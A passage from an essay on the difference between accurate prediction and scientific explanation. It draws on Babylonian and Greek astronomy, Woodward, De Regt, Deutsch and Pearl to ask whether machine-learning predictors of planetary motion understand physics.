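|---|---|---|
| A storm | A sharp fall in the barometer | The weather causes both |
| The height of a flagpole | The length of its shadow | The pole causes the shadow |
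| The tides, before Newton | The Moon's position and phase | Nobody knew how the Moon affects the sea |
| An eclipse in 1999 | The positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon in 2020 | Later positions do not cause earlier eclipses |
| That a sample of salt will dissolve | Someone has cast a spell on it | All salt dissolves in water |

Astronomers deduce past positions from later ones. The JPL tables go back thousands of years, although they are based on observations that are nearly all modern. The Moon's position today can therefore be used to work out when an eclipse occurred in Babylon, but it did not cause that eclipse.

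As with the barometer, an eclipse and its successor one Saros later are both effects of the same cause, the orbits, so the earlier eclipse is a good sign of the later one without causing it. Salmon concludes that an explanation has to mention facts that make a difference to the event. Taking vitamin C does not explain why somebody's cold cleared up within a week if nearly all colds do so anyway.

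### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward made this idea more precise in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, to explain something, we must say what would have happened if an intervention had changed things. Sawing a flagpole in half also halves its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm. A rule explains over the range of interventions under which it holds, so a rule that holds over a wider range can give a deeper explanation.

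In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argued that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of intelligibility is that they can recognise the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who understands gravity can say at once that a hidden companion beside the Sun would pull the Earth into a tighter, faster orbit and shorten the year. A clerk could type the companion's mass into a program and read off the answer of 1.75 hours without knowing why the year gets shorter. The program contains the law, so it can support an explanation in Woodward's sense, but by De Regt's standard the clerk doesn't understand the result.

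### An oracle for every experiment

The physicist David Deutsch (1996) imagined perfect prediction with no explanation in *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*. He begins with a formula that reproduces every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula is easier to remember than the archives and also gives future positions, but in Deutsch's view it expresses no more understanding of the planets' motion than the archives do.

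Deutsch imagines that a visitor from another planet gives us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment. Given the design of a spaceship, it would predict that the ship explodes on take-off, but it would not explain why or suggest a better design. People would still have to know which experiments to ask about. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace laboratories rather than theories. He points out that we already have something similar in the physical world, which gives us the outcome of any experiment we can carry out.

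An engineer could object that the oracle can design a spaceship if someone asks it about enough variations. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and checking a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years. But if each choice helps or harms independently of the others, 101 questions are enough, one about a starting design and one about each change to it. Real designs fall between these two cases, and engineers already improve them by automated search. So prediction combined with search can replace more of an engineer's understanding than Deutsch allows, although somebody has to choose what to vary and what counts as success.

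Pearl makes a related point about speed, comparing machine learning to natural selection, which took millions of years to produce the eyes of eagles and snakes. Humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand years, which Pearl attributes to a mental model of the world that they could alter in imagination. Pearl's argument is that understanding makes invention faster, but it doesn't settle whether invention is possible without understanding.

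The oracle predicts everything correctly by definition, so it would give the right times for next year's eclipses even if an unseen body had just entered the Solar System. A network trained on old orbits has no such guarantee. The thought experiment shows only that successful prediction would not amount to understanding, and it gives no reason to think that a predictor without explanations must fail when a new body appears.

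### Babylonian forecasters and Greek theorists

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used ancient astronomy as an example of prediction without understanding. In a passage from *The Fabric of the Heavens*, reproduced in Science 2.0's *prediction vs understanding*, he and June Goodfield write that the Babylonians' work made eclipses predictable but "no more intelligible than before". They add that the demand for explanations came mainly from Greece, where early thinkers could predict very little. One proposed reason, quoted in Science 2.0's *why greeks were theorists*, is that the Greeks had no tradition of astronomical records or calculation, and so no demand for professional astronomers, and that most of their natural philosophers were men of leisure. The book quoted there warns against generalising too far from this.

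Greek speculation did produce a correct account of eclipses. *On early Greek astronomy* notes that, according to Plato and Theophrastus, the philosopher Anaxagoras explained the cause of lunar eclipses in the fifth century BC. It cites this as evidence against the view that the early philosophers contributed nothing to scientific astronomy. *Cosmic Meteorology* (2021) points out that the Saros told people when an eclipse would happen but not where. The idea that eclipses are shadows eventually allowed forecasters to predict the location too. Halley's forecast for the solar eclipse of 1715 gave the times to within about 4 minutes and the path to within about 30 km. The Babylonian times for solar eclipses had typically been off by nearly two hours.

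Pearl applies Toulmin's contrast to machine learning. The Babylonians were masters of "black-box prediction", while the Greeks imagined tubes full of fire, with small holes that we see as stars. Pearl argues that the Greek habit of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the size of the Earth in the third century BC, which would never have occurred to "a Babylonian curve-fitter". Pearl concludes that learning without models cannot by itself produce human-level AI.

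The measurement is a good example of what a model adds. At noon on the summer solstice, the Sun was overhead at Syene in southern Egypt. At Alexandria, about 5,000 stades to the north, it was 7.2° from overhead, which is a fiftieth of a circle. If the Earth is a sphere and the Sun's rays arrive parallel, the distance round the Earth must be 50 × 5,000, or 250,000 stades. No collection of shadow lengths gives that answer without an assumption about the Earth's shape. (As with the flagpole, the shadow reveals the size of the Earth but does not explain it.)

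The example supports Pearl less than it seems to. The tubes of fire come from Anaximander, who lived some three centuries before Eratosthenes and did not think the Earth was a sphere. Eratosthenes needed one correct idea about the Earth's shape, for which Aristotle had already given evidence. Greek astronomy also became much better at prediction once Hipparchus and Ptolemy had Babylonian records to work from. The history therefore supports combining data with models, as Pearl also recommends.

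Rochberg (2018), a historian of Babylonian science, challenges the idea that the Babylonians merely fitted curves. *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy* examines the late Babylonian schemes for the planets. One scheme for Jupiter divides the zodiac into four zones. Between successive first appearances, Jupiter advances by 30° in the slowest zone, 36° in the fastest and 33.75° in the other two. Another kind of scheme does not use Jupiter's position and makes the steps rise and fall evenly from one appearance to the next. Modern astronomers explain the uneven steps by Jupiter's elliptical orbit.

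Rochberg regards constructing the Babylonian schemes as scientific theorising, continuous with the work of Ptolemy, Copernicus, Kepler and Newton. A model need not resemble what it represents. Rochberg cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's definition, on which one object is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions of interest about the other. The Babylonians wanted dates and positions, and their schemes supplied them. Rochberg adds that the Greek cosmos of turning spheres was no more accurate a picture of reality.

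This is a convincing defence of the Babylonians' ingenuity, but it doesn't refute Toulmin, because Rochberg also finds a "distinct disinterest in cosmology or physical explanation" in the schemes. *Analyzing shell structure from Babylonian and modern times* likewise finds no evidence of a geometrical model. It suggests that the Babylonians may have separated their lunar data into regular cycles, as modern Fourier analysis does, without knowing it.

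Comparing the two pictures of the cosmos as wholes also obscures what the Greeks got right. The Earth's shadow does darken the Moon, even though the Earth is not at the centre of a set of spheres. Their account correctly implies that a larger Earth would cause longer lunar eclipses, whichever body is at the centre. Anaxagoras believed that the Earth was flat and that unseen bodies, as well as the Earth, caused lunar eclipses. A largely false theory can still explain a phenomenon if it is right about the relevant cause.

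### Whether accuracy is evidence of understanding

The case against treating accurate predictors as scientific theories combines Woodward's account with the limits of training data:

1. To explain a phenomenon, one must be able to say what would happen if conditions were different.
2. A predictor fitted to past observations can answer such questions only for the conditions its data cover.
3. Therefore, its accuracy in those conditions is no evidence that it explains or understands the phenomenon.

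One objection is that explaining takes more than answering what-if questions. Newton could say how a planet would move if the Sun were heavier, but not how the Sun pulls on it across empty space. In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), he admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity and declined to invent one. Leibniz complained that leaving gravity without a cause made it an occult quality.

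Newton's law explains orbits even though it leaves gravity itself unexplained. Every explanation stops somewhere, and if each one required a further cause, nobody would ever have explained anything. De Regt uses the case of Newtonian gravity to argue that standards of intelligibility change, since later physicists came to accept action at a distance.

Kepler's laws raise the opposite worry, that the requirement is too strict. They don't include forces, but they do explain something, since the third law gives the length of a planet's year at any distance from the Sun. But it can't be used to predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier. It is sensible to conclude, as Woodward did, that explanation comes in degrees. A network that correctly predicts the effects of a few hypothetical changes then partly meets the requirement, as Kepler's laws do.

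A table of every possible planetary system could in principle answer all of these questions perfectly without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar case in 1981. He imagined a machine that held an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a stored list, and argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. Correct answers are therefore not sufficient for understanding, but the argument above requires only that they are necessary, and the table is not a counterexample to that.

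The table is also impossible to build. Ten bodies, each with a mass, three coordinates and three components of velocity, are described by 70 numbers. If each number can take 1,000 values, the table has 10²¹⁰ entries, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A network with 109 million connections can't store such a table. If it gave correct answers for systems picked at random from the whole range, it would have to use something much more compact, and a law is the obvious candidate.

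Fitted predictors can sometimes be used to answer what-if questions outside the range of their training data. An interaction network trained on six bodies made usable forecasts for twelve, and a network given logarithms as inputs can extend an inverse-square law to distances absent from its training data. Such predictions depend on the predictor's inductive bias, which may be wrong for the new case.

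Newton's theory also went beyond the evidence for it, and was slightly wrong about Mercury. The error is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full turn. Yet Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises of an explanation to be true, so they would have to say that Newton's theory never explained any orbit. They accept such consequences because otherwise an account would count as a correct explanation until somebody refuted it. It seems better to say that a theory explains over the range in which its predictions about what would happen under different conditions are right, or very nearly right. That range includes almost any arrangement of slow-moving bodies in weak gravity for Newton's theory, but only one arrangement for the Saros.

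Newton's theory was also easier to repair than a network would be, because its law is separate from the list of bodies. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that a theory makes predictions only when combined with further assumptions. Predicting the path of Uranus from universal gravitation, for example, requires assumptions about which planets exist. When a prediction fails, either the law or an assumption may be wrong. Uranus strayed from its predicted path because the list of planets was incomplete, while the error in Mercury's predicted orbit came from the law itself.

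The paper argues that a trained network, too, needs an input to make a prediction, and that this input is explanatory. This uses the word "explanatory" too broadly. A scribe needs the date of the last eclipse to predict the next one, but that date doesn't explain why the next one happens.

Accuracy in familiar conditions can be some evidence of understanding, but it is very weak evidence when predictors without the right law do almost as well. A result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that one predictor in five has the right law, and that 95 per cent of those pass a held-out test, but so do 90 per cent of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a predictor has the right law from 20 to only 21 per cent. If the test instead adds a heavy new body, and 90 per cent of the predictors with the right law pass but only 5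 per cent of the others do, a pass raises the probability to 82 per cent. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the network that fitted ellipses even gave better long forecasts than the one that computed forces.

Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, tested the same problem in ordinary statistics. They simulated 28,800 datasets with known causes and fitted more than 1.7 million models to them. Choosing the model that predicted best was a safe way to find the one that best recovered the true effects only if the models compared were sufficiently consistent with the real causal structure.

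A small example shows how the two can separate. Let each unit of fertiliser *x* add one unit to a crop's yield *y*, and let the greenness *z* of the field at harvest depend on both:

$$y=x+e,\qquad z=x+y+u,$$

where *e* and *u* are independent random errors with a variance of 1. The best forecast of the yield from the fertiliser alone is *x*, with a mean squared error of 1. With greenness as an extra input, the best forecast is *z*/2, and the error falls to ½. The second model predicts twice as well by this measure but gives fertiliser a weight of zero. A farmer who read it as an explanation would stop fertilising the field.

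Even a successful forecast of something new can be luck. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto within about 6° of where Percival Lowell had predicted a planet of about seven Earth masses. Scholz and Bürkner describe Pluto's discovery as explaining why Uranus and Neptune had strayed from their predicted paths, but Pluto has only about 1/460 of the Earth's mass, far too little to have had that effect. The discrepancies disappeared once astronomers used a better estimate of Neptune's mass from the Voyager 2 spacecraft.

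### Understanding through a network nobody understands

Scientists may still learn something about the world from a predictor whose workings they cannot follow, though *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) casts doubt on this. It argues that understanding is almost all that matters in the natural sciences in the long run, and that AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures, succeeded on a kind of problem where performance matters instead.

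Emily Sullivan defended opaque models in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the difficulty of following the calculation. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that recognises melanoma from photographs can add to their understanding. A network said to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such support, and its accuracy reveals little about the cause.

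Suppose a network predicts Saturn's departures from its Kepler orbit much better when it also receives Jupiter's position. An astronomer who knows about gravity can reasonably conclude, without inspecting the network's weights, that Jupiter is pulling on Saturn. One who doesn't know about gravity learns only that Jupiter's position helps to predict Saturn's.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied, also in 2022, that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. To have an explanation, a scientist would need to know how the network gets from its inputs to its answer. In the example of Saturn, the network's success shows that Jupiter matters but not how its pull depends on distance. Eamon Duede (2023) took the middle position that opacity does little harm if scientists use a network to find a hypothesis and then test it by other means.

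In their work on the solar system, Lemos and colleagues used a neural network to help find a formula, which they could then read and test without the network. Räz and Beisbart seem right that the explanation came from the formula, and Sullivan is right that an opaque model can contribute to understanding.

Another possibility is that the machine itself understands. Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and De Regt (2024) proposed testing people and machines in the same way, by what they can do. The test starts with questions about facts, then moves to explanations, and finally to what would happen in different circumstances. A language model might pass by repeating a textbook, which is a practical version of Block's objection. NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics reduce this risk by altering the laws so the textbook answer is wrong. Anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious insight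 will reject any such test, but the same objection would apply to exams for human students.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a network "has learned physics" can mean that it predicts well, that it will be right about new bodies, or that it (or its user) understands why bodies move as they do. Each can be true without the others.

| Forecaster | Accurate in familiar conditions | Right about a new body | Understands the motion |
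|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe with a Saros table | Yes | No | No |
| User of an all-predicting oracle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Astronomer who knows Newton's laws but has not detected the body | Yes | No | Yes |
| Physicist with the exact equations of a chaotic system | Only for a short time | Only for a short time | Yes |

Chaos limits prediction even for somebody who understands a system completely. The Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, describes a network that learned from data alone to forecast a chaotic system eight Lyapunov times ahead. Over that period an initial error of 0.01 per cent grows to about 30 per cent. Combining the network with a model of the physics extended the forecast to twelve Lyapunov times. The network forecast well without the equations,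 whereas a physicist who knows them may forecast badly from poor measurements. Sanjuán therefore treats prediction and understanding as separate aims, both necessary to science.

The claims also need different tests. A held-out score is evidence of accuracy in familiar conditions. To find out whether a predictor generalises to new bodies, researchers have to add bodies that pull on the others. To test understanding, they have to ask for an explanation and check what it implies for cases its author has not seen.

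How much understanding a forecaster needs depends on the decision the forecast is for. A satellite operator who wants to avoid a collision tomorrow needs only a correct forecast. If a solar storm is coming, the operator also has to judge whether the forecast will still hold, and it helps to know that the forecast assumes a calm atmosphere. Deutsch makes the same point about the weather, arguing that people should take more precautions if tomorrow's wind comes from a distant hurricane than if it comes from a nearby area of high pressure, even when the forecast for tomorrow is the same.
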